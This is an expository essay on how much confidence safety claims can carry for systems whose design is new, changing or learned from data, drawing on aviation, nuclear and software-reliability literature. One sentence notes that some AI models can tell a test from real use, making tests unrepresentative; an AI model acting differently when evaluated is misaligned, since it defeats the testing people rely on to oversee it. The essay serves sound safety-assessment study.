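# Justified confidence in safety claims for engineered systems whose design is unsettled

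## What a safety claim says, and what it means for a design to be unsettled

Engineers and regulators often have to say how safe a complex machine will be before anyone has used it for long, and sometimes before anyone has finished designing it. A safety claim is a statement that a named system, used in a stated way, will cause a stated harm at no more than a stated rate. Aircraft, urban trains and reactor shutdown systems operate under such claims, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to make them about their models. A claim needs more or less evidence depending on its exact terms, and how much anyone can gather depends heavily on whether the design has settled.

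### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

The best-known safety claim comes from civil aviation. US rules for large passenger aircraft require any "catastrophic" failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines as a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains this number in enough detail for a reader to identify the parts of the claim.

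The system in this claim is narrower than a whole airliner, because the limit applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all control over the elevators. The stated use is flight in an aircraft built to the approved design and flown and maintained by approved procedures, so the claim no longer applies if the airline skips inspections. The harm is two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA tolerates higher rates for lesser harms, up to about one in ten million flight hours for a failure that could kill or badly injure a few people.

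The rate is an average. It is the number of times the failure is expected to occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The period is therefore the working life of the fleet, almost all of which is still to come on the day of approval.

Flight hours are only one possible unit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. For a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else goes wrong, they suggest using the probability of failure per demand.

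A requirement of no more than one failure per billion hours looks quite modest when applied to a whole fleet, even though a billion hours is about 115,000 years. If 1,000 aircraft each fly roughly 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, they fly about 100 million hours in total. At one failure per billion hours, the chance of at least one failure in that time is about 0.1. Littlewood and Strigini give the same figure and consider the requirement reasonable, because the system is one of many on the aircraft that could cause a disaster.

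The FAA traces the one-in-a-billion figure to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one severe accident per ten million hours from all system faults combined. Checking every hazard against a shared limit proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours.

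So the figure rests on a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. If all hundred conditions were at the limit, the imaginary fleet above would have about ten catastrophes on average in its 30 years. The FAA says its numbers are not accident-rate goals, and it keeps them because the safety of aircraft in service under them has been acceptable.

It also requires more than a low calculated probability. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure, and a calculated probability of one in a billion does not count if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledges that US regulations did not previously prevent approval of an aircraft with a hidden failure that could combine with a second one to cause a catastrophe. A rule that took effect in September 2024 requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such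 pairs.

### Reliable and still dangerous

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires, for a stated time and in a stated environment. Safety is about harm. A system can be reliable without being safe, or safe without being reliable, although people use one as a stand-in for the other, often without problems.

A train that stops at every small fault is unreliable but fairly safe. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses a failed train coming to a halt as its example of a safe failure. Conversely, a system can do harm even when every component meets its requirements, because the requirements were wrong or the parts interacted in a way nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of the worst recent accidents to this type of failure, alone or combined with a broken part, including the loss of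 the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. On the 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading, as its specification required, so it would have passed a test against that specification.

They trace such accidents to engineers who drew the boundary of the system too narrowly, including only the machine and its immediate operators. Engineers can make the same mistake when they choose the "named system" in a safety claim. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an alarm that warns an operator of danger. Its effect on safety depends on how often it misses a real danger, how often it gives a false alarm, and what the operator has learned to do when it sounds. A claim about the alarm alone leaves out the operator's response.

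The environment matters just as much. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

### Faults that every copy shares

Seals crack and bearings wear out. Engineers can measure how often by watching many copies of the part, and each copy tends to fail at its own time. A design fault is different: it is a mistake in the design itself, so every copy has it from the first day, and it does nothing until the right circumstances arise. Software does not wear out, so its failures are all of this kind. (The FAA uses other words. It calls a mistake in design an "error" and reserves "failure" for the moment when something stops working as intended.)

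An episode from 2025 shows the difference in scale. On 30 October an Airbus A320 flown by JetBlue pitched nose-down near Tampa without any command from the crew. Ten people were hurt, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025). Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to its notice to airlines, which AeroInside quotes, the weakness was in one type of flight-control computer running one version of its software. Mechanics could have replaced a worn part on one aircraft, but the order to act covered some 6,000 jets, more than half of the A320 family in service, according to industry sources in The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, calls the computer's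 malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" in the Tampa event.

The one-in-a-billion figure works much better for wear than for design faults. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, the requirement did not cover software faults at all. The committee behind the aviation software standard had looked for a way to estimate the probability of errors remaining after checking, but concluded that no available method gave trustworthy results, so it asked for good engineering practice instead.

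The FAA still takes that route. It accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for a complex system, and asks for "development assurance", a planned programme of checks on the requirements, design and implementation that is stricter when the possible harm is worse. Littlewood and Strigini object that if the billion-hour figure really came from a risk analysis, it would have to cover every failure, including those caused by design. That seems right, because a crash is just as bad for passengers whichever sort of fault causes it.

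### The failure rate and the confidence in it

A safety claim involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The first is the system's failure rate in use, measured per hour, per demand or per mission. The second is confidence, the probability that the claim about that rate is true, given the assessor's evidence. Littlewood and Strigini treat the failure rate as unknown and describe an assessor's belief as a probability distribution over its possible values. New evidence changes this distribution but not the system itself. The incident and the inquiry after it changed how much anyone should trust the A320's software, even though the software was no more dangerous on 31 October than on 29 October.

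Confidence can matter more than the rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor is 95 per cent sure that an analysis is sound and that the failure rate is one in a billion per hour. She gives the other 5 per cent to the possibility that the analysis missed a design fault, in which case the rate is one in 100,000. Her overall probability of a catastrophe in the next hour is then

0.95 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷,

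or about one in two million, which is 500 times the rate in the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Improving the hardware from one in a billion to one in ten billion would barely move the total, whereas halving the doubt would roughly halve it.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same 95 per cent to illustrate what careful engineering can deliver, which leaves an estimated 5 per cent chance that the system contains faults. The FAA wants "convincing evidence" and an "adequate level of confidence" but doesn't put a number on either.

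### Four ways a design can be unsettled

The FAA calls a settled design "conventional", meaning that its function, technology and intended use all match, or closely resemble, those of approved systems in common use. For a very simple conventional installation, the agency may accept experienced engineering judgement without any calculation, even where a failure would be catastrophic. A design can fall short of being conventional in four ways, and more than one can apply to the same system.

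Some designs do not exist yet. One example is an AI system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, built by a method nobody can yet describe. The dispute over the safety of advanced AI is largely about how to judge such a system. An assessor has no parts to test and no failure modes to list. The claim can identify the system only by what it will do, so it covers every design that could do it, good or bad. Earlier products are of limited help. Littlewood and Strigini report the common belief that the risk of unforeseen behaviour rises with novelty, but add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

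Other designs are partly complete, like an airliner whose makers have fixed the layout of its flight controls but have not yet written the software. Bloomfield and Rushby break assurance into steps, so an assessor can say which parts are missing. She can already ask whether the requirements would keep the aircraft safe, and whether the specifications written so far meet those requirements. She cannot yet check that the finished system matches its specifications, or that anything extra in it, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm. Her earlier answers are also provisional, because engineers often discover new hazards while they build and then have to revise the requirements.

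A complete design may change after the assessment, as the A320's did. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) describes the software remedy as essentially the reversal of a recent update, and EASA's directive banned the newer version, L104, while accepting L103+. After such a change, the assessor loses the link between the evidence and the machine in use, since the tests and flying hours belong to an earlier version.

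The FAA requires, at a minimum, an assessment of how any modification affects the existing safety analysis. The result may be a one-line statement that the old analysis still applies, or a new programme of work. Repairs also need assessment. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the damage to reliability, and they see no way to become confident in the fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure. They cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

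Finally, a design may come from data. For the software that a self-driving car uses to recognise pedestrians, engineers chose the training examples and the training method, and the training produced the rules that the software follows. Such a system can be complete and frozen, and an assessor can run it as often as she likes, which is a large advantage over judging a machine that has not been built. But she has no specification to check it against and no account of why it behaves as it does.

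Bloomfield and Rushby think the inner workings of such systems are too opaque to be understood well enough for high confidence, and they would surround learned components with simpler systems that can catch their mistakes. They acknowledge a rival school that tries to assure the learned components themselves by training and examining them carefully. They also admit that their approach is hard to apply to a car, because a simpler system that has to detect other vehicles may itself need machine learning.

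The grounds for believing a safety claim are much the same whichever way a design is unsettled. Testing is the most direct, but no feasible amount of testing alone can establish a rate as low as one in a billion. Engineers also rely on the service record of earlier designs, redundancy and its associated reliability models, and mathematical proof. A safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, can combine these. Every stage also involves expert judgement, which may provide most of the grounds for believing a claim about a design that does not yet exist.

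## What testing without a failure can show

The best possible result from testing a safety-critical system is that nothing fails. Suppose engineers run a new control program for 1,000 hours under realistic conditions without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that such a result lets an assessor with no other evidence predict roughly another 1,000 hours ahead.

### From clean hours to a prediction

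A design fault is in a program from the start, but the inputs that trigger it arrive from the outside world at random times. If the program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). For example, if λ is one per 1,000 hours, the chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure is e^(−1), or about 0.37.

Littlewood and Strigini use a gamma distribution for the assessor's prior belief about λ, meaning her belief before the test. The gamma distribution is a standard family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. Its height at each λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and its average is a/b. Very roughly, it is the belief of someone who has already seen a failures in b hours.

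The program then runs for t₀ hours without failing. To update her belief she applies Bayes' theorem: she multiplies the height of the curve at each λ by the chance of the observed result at that λ, which is e^(−λt₀), and rescales. The product is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−(b+t₀)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with b + t₀ in place of b. So clean testing just adds its hours to b. (Each failure would have added one to a.)

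Finally she averages e^(−λt), the chance of surviving a further t hours, over her updated belief. The result is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

To isolate what the test contributes, Littlewood and Strigini use a prior meant to represent ignorance. It treats every value of λ as equally likely, which amounts to setting a = 1 and b = 0 and reduces the formula to t₀ / (t₀ + t). They avoid setting a and b close to zero, which seems natural, because with no failures in the data the resulting curve is not a probability distribution.

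After 1,000 hours without a failure, then, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 is 0.5, and the chance of surviving the next 9,000 is 0.1. A 0.5 chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure. The authors admit that this prior is rather unrealistic. It gives a rate between 100 and 101 failures per hour the same weight as a rate between zero and one, and no engineer would consider those equally likely for a program that starts up.

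### The classical bound

Statisticians who avoid priors reach much the same result. If the true failure rate is λ, the chance of t₀ hours without a failure is e^(−λt₀), which drops below 5 per cent once λt₀ passes 3. A tester who sees no failures in t₀ hours can therefore rule out, at the 95 per cent level, any rate above 3/t₀. To claim a given mean time to failure, she needs about three times that many failure-free hours, or 4.6 times as many at the 99 per cent level. The rule works for any unit of exposure, including demands on a shutdown system or miles driven by driverless cars.

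Supporting a claim of no more than one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table containing this figure from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. A fleet of 1,000 airliners flying for 30 years would accumulate about a thirtieth of those hours.

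The classical 95 per cent describes how often the method would be right over many repetitions, not the probability that this particular claim is true. With the flat prior above, the two numbers happen to coincide. Littlewood and Strigini say that classical and Bayesian results generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior beliefs are extremely strong.

### More copies and faster tests

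Testing many copies at once would still take too long to demonstrate very high reliability. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated the wait in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, 114,155 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. An estimate based on one failure would also have a very large statistical error, and they thought budgets for such expensive equipment rarely allowed more than ten copies.

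Even 114 years is optimistic, because that figure depends on treating hours on different copies as interchangeable. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter, which returns to zero after 65,535 and makes the next run fail. If the program runs ten times a second, that happens after about an hour and fifty minutes, so a test of a million copies for an hour each would record a million hours without a failure and not reveal the fault.

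Speeding up the tests helps more, at least for systems that rarely have to act. The required testing depends on the number of inputs, so a system that receives few inputs in service needs few tests per hour of claimed operation. Butler and Finelli suppose that each test takes a tenth of a second. For the same one-in-a-billion target, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. The time falls to about 32 years for one input an hour, 1.3 years for one a day, and 16 days for one a month.

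Flight-control computers receive ten or more inputs a second, which puts them at the unfavourable end of this scale. Butler and Finelli also warn that slower systems usually do more work on each input, so a tenth of a second per input is optimistic for them. Someone must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

Engineers can also shorten the testing of physical structures by using conditions harsher than any in service. A beam that holds twice its expected load will very probably hold the normal one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this relies on a continuous relation between stress and failure, which software normally lacks. Software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program that copes with heavy traffic may still fail when traffic is light.

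### Finding and fixing faults

Few programs pass their first long test. Usually one fails, engineers fix the fault responsible and the testing resumes. Statisticians have built "reliability growth models" that extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures, and Littlewood and Strigini consider them accurate in many cases for modest targets. They also show how quickly the effort mounts, using data from the testing of a command-and-control system:

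| Failures so far | Total running time on test | Estimated mean time to next failure | Running time divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold while the amount of testing grew almost twelvefold. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern throughout their work. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

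Butler and Finelli extended the same sort of curve to the failure rates required in aviation, using data from six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. They assumed that each further fix would cut the failure rate by the same proportion. On that assumption, the program would reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

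After any such fix, Daniels and Tudor would restart the testing unless the engineers can show why the earlier results still apply. Littlewood and Wright took a stricter approach in 1997, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) revisits their work. Under this approach, an assessor still counts the failure and assumes that the fix changed nothing. Starting from a flat prior, she needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99 per cent sure that the next 46 will also be free of failures. After one failure the total rises to 9,229, and after two to 13,855.

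The problem is worst for a design that keeps changing. If a maker releases a new version every month, each version accumulates at most one month of operating time per copy in use.

### How much the prior has to carry

If testing contributes so little at these levels, an assessor who is confident of a very low failure rate must have been confident before the test. Littlewood and Strigini show how confident the assessor must have been. Suppose a program is required to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has so far run for 1,000 hours without one. Setting their formula equal to one half gives the combinations of a and b that would justify accepting the program.

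One of these priors has a = 0.11 and b = 837. An assessor who held it would already have given the program a 0.458 chance of lasting a million hours before the test, and the whole test would have raised that only to 0.5. Other acceptable priors are worse. With a = 0.5, she has to start at 0.499. The authors think none of these is a reasonable starting point without a scientific basis for such strong belief.

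The same formula applies to a design that does not exist yet. When t₀ is zero, it reduces to (b / (b + t))ᵃ, which depends only on the prior and t.

### When an assessor can state only part of a prior

Very few engineers could say whether a = 0.11 describes their beliefs, but many could make a partial statement such as "I'm 99 per cent sure that it fails less than once in 2,000 demands". Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for using such statements. The statistician considers every prior that fits the statement and reports the worst conclusion that any of them would support.

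The engineer who is 99 per cent sure of one in 2,000, or 0.0005, is an example from 2011 in Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The worst prior that fits her statement puts all of the 99 per cent at exactly 0.0005, and the remaining 1 per cent on a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

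0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495,

which is 21 times the figure she was nearly sure of. Once again, the doubt supplies almost all of it. Before any testing, the number she can safely use will always be larger than her doubt, however good the system she has in mind.

Suppose the system now handles 50 demands correctly. A system that always fails could not have passed, so the worst prior must assign the 1 per cent to a lower failure rate. The tests would almost certainly have exposed a system that fails very often, and one that hardly ever fails adds little to the risk. The worst case is therefore a system in between, which fails about once in 50 demands. Such a system has a 36 per cent chance of passing all 50 tests, so its share of her belief falls from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. The chance of failure on the next demand falls to 0.000573.

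Someone who started with a flat prior would put the chance of failure after the same 50 tests at about 0.019, which is 33 times the engineer's figure. The difference comes entirely from her original 99 per cent, and the method cannot check whether that was justified.

However many clean demands follow, her figure never drops below 0.0005, because the worst prior gives no probability to any lower failure rate. Bishop and colleagues find this limit too harsh, since most people would take a very long clean run as evidence of a very low failure rate. They avoid it by letting her give some probability to the system having no faults. Even a small probability of perfection grows towards certainty as clean demands accumulate. They expect experts to be happier saying that a very simple program, backed by some formal proof, may have no faults than saying that a complex program certainly has faults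 but will almost never fail.

An assessor who specifies less about the prior needs more failure-free tests to support the same claim. Salako and Muhammad started with a flat prior that required 4,602 failure-free demands. When they specified only that prior's total probability in each of three ranges, the requirement rose to 46,861. They acknowledge that at very high levels of reliability the partial prior will still strongly influence the answer. The method is useful because it makes an assessor's assumptions fewer and easier to inspect, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

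### Modest claims are within reach

Testing is still useful despite these limits. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that people kept crediting their 1993 paper with a hard limit on the reliability that testing can support, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had proposed no such limit. The reliability that testing can support depends on the system, and they thought it absurd to apply the same limit to a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code and to air traffic control. They also accepted that much faster and cheaper computers had made it feasible to simulate far more tests than in 1993.

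The British nuclear reactor Sizewell B is the best example of what testing without a failure can show. Its software-based protection system was originally meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the revised figure because of how the makers had produced and analysed the code, and representative testing later supported it with high confidence. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 demands without a failure.

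Claims are also easier to support when they cover a shorter period. Even with the flat prior, 1,000 hours without a failure give a 99 per cent chance of no failure in the next ten. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe "confidence bootstrapping", a scheme that Bishop and others devised for driverless cars. The operator starts with limited deployment and a prediction over a short period. Each stretch of safe driving then supports a stronger prediction. The scheme limits the early risk, but passengers and other road users still bear it while the evidence is being gathered.

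Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, still hold that nobody can demonstrate in advance that a system meets the most demanding reliability targets, and they expect this to remain true. The targets have also become stricter. Sizewell B's whole protection system had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, but by 2011 the figure for the EPR, a newer reactor proposed for Britain, was once in a billion.

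### Whether the tests resemble real use

Every calculation so far assumes representative testing, meaning that conditions occur in the same proportions in testing as in service. Daniels and Tudor challenge this assumption with a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. At the end of 28 February, the flat-prior formula would give it a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving the next day.

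Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is a textbook mistake. If the date can affect the program, the tests must sample the dates on which people will use it. They say that statistics shouldn't be abandoned just because people can do it badly. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) similarly objects that the critics' examples break the conditions of the model they criticise, which assumes that each run has the same chance of failure whatever happened before. Littlewood and Strigini think a reactor protection system comes close to meeting those conditions, because a year may pass between one demand and the next.

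The reply is correct about the statistics, but a tester must realise that dates matter before sampling them properly. Daniels and Tudor are right that it is very hard to list everything in the environment that a program depends on. Engineers who have used similar systems for decades have a fairly good list. For a new kind of system, or an old one in a new setting, the list is partly guesswork, and a long run without failures can't reveal what is missing from it. Some AI models can also tell a test from real use, which could make the tests unrepresentative however carefully testers choose their cases.

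The assumption that tests are independent is another weak point. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report that small departures from independence can significantly affect the conservative results.

### Whether the judge is right

The calculations also assume a perfect "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each test was a pass. This is simple for some systems but a difficult engineering problem for others, such as the driverless-car safety monitor in Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper. The monitor either lets the car carry out its plan or steps in. If it brakes and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to work out what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation, and an inaccurate simulation can lead to a wrong verdict. Salako and Muhammad leave errors in these verdicts out of their model.

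Suppose a monitor fails once after a long clean run, and the log correctly records the failure but does not show whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. With this vague record, an assessor using conservative inference can regain her confidence after enough further clean decisions. If the log shows a false alarm, and she has not ruled out that a good monitor might never raise one, she may never regain it. The worst-case prior may be one in which a good monitor's only mistakes are missed dangers, so a single false alarm proves that this monitor is not good. The vaguer record therefore gives the more favourable answer, even though she uses it as cautiously as the method allows. She can avoid this if she has evidence that even a good monitor makes both kinds of mistake at some minimum rate.

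These doubts matter more when simulation is fast. In their 2011 paper Littlewood and Strigini noted that once the number of tests is no longer the constraint, confidence is limited by trust in the oracle and in the test harness, the equipment that feeds the system its inputs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessor is 99 per cent sure that both are sound, and that otherwise the set-up would report a pass whatever happened. If it did, the results would be no evidence, and her estimate would remain what it was before the tests, one failure in 100 demands. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, to her probability of failure on the next demand. More simulated tests cannot reduce this contribution. Passes even raise it slightly, because they are more likely from a set-up that always reports a pass than from a sound one.

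## What the service record of earlier designs can show

Nobody can run a flight-control system for a billion hours before approving it, yet jetliners have proved about as reliable in service as the approval calculations predicted. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that this reliability owes little to the calculations. In his account, manufacturers and regulators rely mainly on the service record of earlier aircraft (their failures and failure-free hours in real use) and keep new aircraft similar enough for that record to apply.

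### How jetliners met predictions that nobody could test

Downer, who works in science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, starts from the fact that it is hard to make a test resemble real use, which philosophers call the problem of relevance. To see whether an engine survives a bird strike, for example, testers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and specialists still argue about what type of bird to use, how many and at what speed.

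Such doubts matter little for a machine that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours. Downer points out in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that engineers must anticipate events ten times rarer for each extra "nine" of reliability, such as when going from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent. If only one failure is allowed in a billion hours, almost any overlooked detail could matter.

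Some scholars of engineering find this too demanding. According to Downer, Walter Vincenti held that engineers want useful knowledge and seldom need certainty, and Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer agrees about pocket computers and space rockets. But a claim of one failure in a billion hours is a claim to near-certainty, and working most of the time is not nearly enough to support it. He does take from Constant an important account of how engineers learn from failure.

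That learning is one part of Downer's solution to the puzzle. The other two are the service record and what he calls design stability.

Airlines buy thousands of nearly identical aircraft and often fly them for more than 20 hours a day, so faults too rare to show up in any test eventually appear in service. Design stability is the industry's reluctance to depart from designs with a long service record. Manufacturers have refined the same basic airframe for almost seventy years. Electronic flight controls and composite materials could save weight and fuel, but manufacturers didn't adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades.

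When something fails on an airliner, investigators may search the ocean floor for years to find out why, and manufacturers then change the design. All airliners have oval windows, for instance, because of two Comet crashes in the 1950s. Boeing collects such lessons in a book that its engineers consult when they plan a new airliner.

A stable design, a record of flying hours and lessons from failures would each be much less useful alone. Many of the lessons are very specific, such as how metal fatigues around a certain pattern of rivets in damp, salty air, and would be useless for a radically new airframe. A stable design lets the lessons accumulate and keeps old flying hours relevant to new aircraft. The flying hours supply the failures from which engineers learn. Manufacturers need those lessons to make the failure rate low, but a regulator can predict the rate from the record and a similar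 design alone. The regulator could predict the rate of a mediocre aircraft just as well if it closely resembled earlier mediocre ones.

Even this record can't confirm the one-in-a-billion figure for each failure condition separately, because at that rate a whole fleet would probably never experience any particular condition. The regulator therefore still has to rely on inference for any single system. But a hundred conditions at the limit would cause about ten catastrophes in a large fleet, so if there are far fewer, that is good evidence that the conditions stay within their combined limit.

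### Concorde and nuclear reactors

If Downer is right, an aircraft that abandons the standard design should turn out less safe than its approval implied. His example is Concorde, which cruised at more than twice the speed of any jetliner now flying. That speed required a new wing shape, which required a steep landing angle, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. The speed also required heat-resistant alloys, which had to withstand unprecedented fatigue.

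Only 14 Concordes entered service. By Downer's count, they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, and one crashed, on take-off from Paris in July 2000. He compares this with about 232 million flights by the Boeing 737 over the same period. That figure looks too high, because it would mean about 23,500 flights a day for 27 years, and Boeing had delivered fewer than 5,000 of the aircraft by 2003. Even a tenth of it, though, would be over 400 times Concorde's total.

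A better comparison comes from a 1998 study by Barnett and Wang, which Downer also cites. A traveller who took a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash. That is a risk of about one in ten million per flight, compared with one in 50,000 for Concorde.

Because Concorde crashed only once, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its crash rate is wide, from about one in 9,000 flights to one in two million. Even the lowest rate in that range is five times the ordinary risk, so Concorde was almost certainly more dangerous than other airliners, though nobody can say by how much. There is also some evidence that its unusual design was to blame. Downer reports that placing several engines in a single housing, which regulations forbid on other jetliners, contributed to the crash.

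Concorde carried passengers for 24 years, on almost 50,000 flights, before its first fatal accident. By the classical rule, that record excludes only fatal accident rates worse than about one in 17,000 flights. Downer thinks that regulators should have refused to approve such an unprecedented design, and that they probably would have without the huge British and French political investment in it.

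The same problem is worse for nuclear reactors. There are far fewer reactors than jetliners, but a meltdown is much worse than a crash, so Downer thinks both need roughly the same reliability per hour. About 400 power reactors were operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the 1950s, they would have accumulated only roughly 200 million hours. Supporting a claim of one failure per billion hours would take three billion.

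Those hours would also belong to many different designs. Some reactors use pressurised water, others boiling water or gas, and each type has gone through several generations. Even two reactors of the same type and generation differ, because builders adapt them to the local risk of earthquakes and floods. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how little those reactors had in common with others. Downer replies that if an accident at one plant reveals little about another, then years without an accident must also reveal little.

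Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do. Serious nuclear accidents have been far more frequent than nuclear regulators predicted.

### Trusting a method because it has worked before

Developers who have no closely similar product to cite may instead argue that the same team has followed the same process many times and the results have always been safe. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper works out how strongly such a record supports a safety claim.

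They treat each project as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, where success means that the product really does meet its very demanding target. If an assessor starts from a flat prior and sees n successes in n projects, her expected chance of success on the next one is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

In effect, she adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After ten successes in a row, the result is 11/12, or about 0.92, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that the next product misses its target. Reaching 0.99 takes 98 successes in a row, and reaching 0.999 takes 998.

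Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because the next project may not resemble the earlier ones. The successes are also hard to count. An earlier product counts only if somebody knows that it met its target, and confirming a very low failure rate takes an enormous service record, so a reactor builder may not know whether n, the number of successes, is ten or zero.

If an assessor starts with a stronger belief in the method, one more success adds little to it, and she needs grounds for that initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini found that the history of software engineering was full of strong claims for particular methods, with little evidence for most of them.

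### How similar is similar enough

An old record can mislead about a new design in two ways. The old sample may be too small, which statisticians know how to handle, or the new design may not belong with the old ones, which they have no accepted method for handling. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether an automatic landing system is similar to an electronic flight-control system and, if so, how similar. To answer, someone would have to measure how similar the two systems are in the problem each solves, the way each was developed and the finished product.

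A count of changed lines would not show whether an earlier program's service record applies to its replacement, because two programs that differ by a single line may behave identically until they receive the one input for which that line matters. The setting also matters. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, warn that manufacturers' evidence from similar control systems in different industries may differ in significant ways.

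Regulators often settle for a judgement that the new system is no worse than the old one. US rules give simplified approval to a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent". Littlewood and colleagues calculated what such a judgement can support. Suppose that the old system is known to fail with probability p on each demand, and that the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse. The highest expected failure probability for the new system is then

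1 − c × (1 − p).

With p at one in 1,000 and c at 99 per cent, this comes to about 0.011, or 11 times the old figure. Nearly all of it again comes from the 1 per cent of doubt.

Their paper also shows, more surprisingly, that even an assessor who is certain that the new system is better can become overconfident if she starts from her beliefs about the old system and then updates them with test results from the new one. As an invented example, suppose she thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the old program failed on every demand and a 90 per cent chance that it failed once in 10,000. For the new program, the worse possibility is only one failure in 50 demands. The new program then passes 50 tests. If she starts from her beliefs about the old program, the tests rule out the worse possibility and she expects one failure in 10,000 demands. But the improvement made the fault harder to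 detect, because a program that fails once in 50 demands passes 50 tests about a third of the time. The correct expected failure rate is therefore nearly nine times higher.

In aviation, judging how similar a new design is to earlier ones depends partly on culture. Downer notes that regulators could demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification", but could never perfectly define a light modification. He thinks the system worked because people at companies like Boeing understood why restraint mattered, even when it was expensive and hard to justify.

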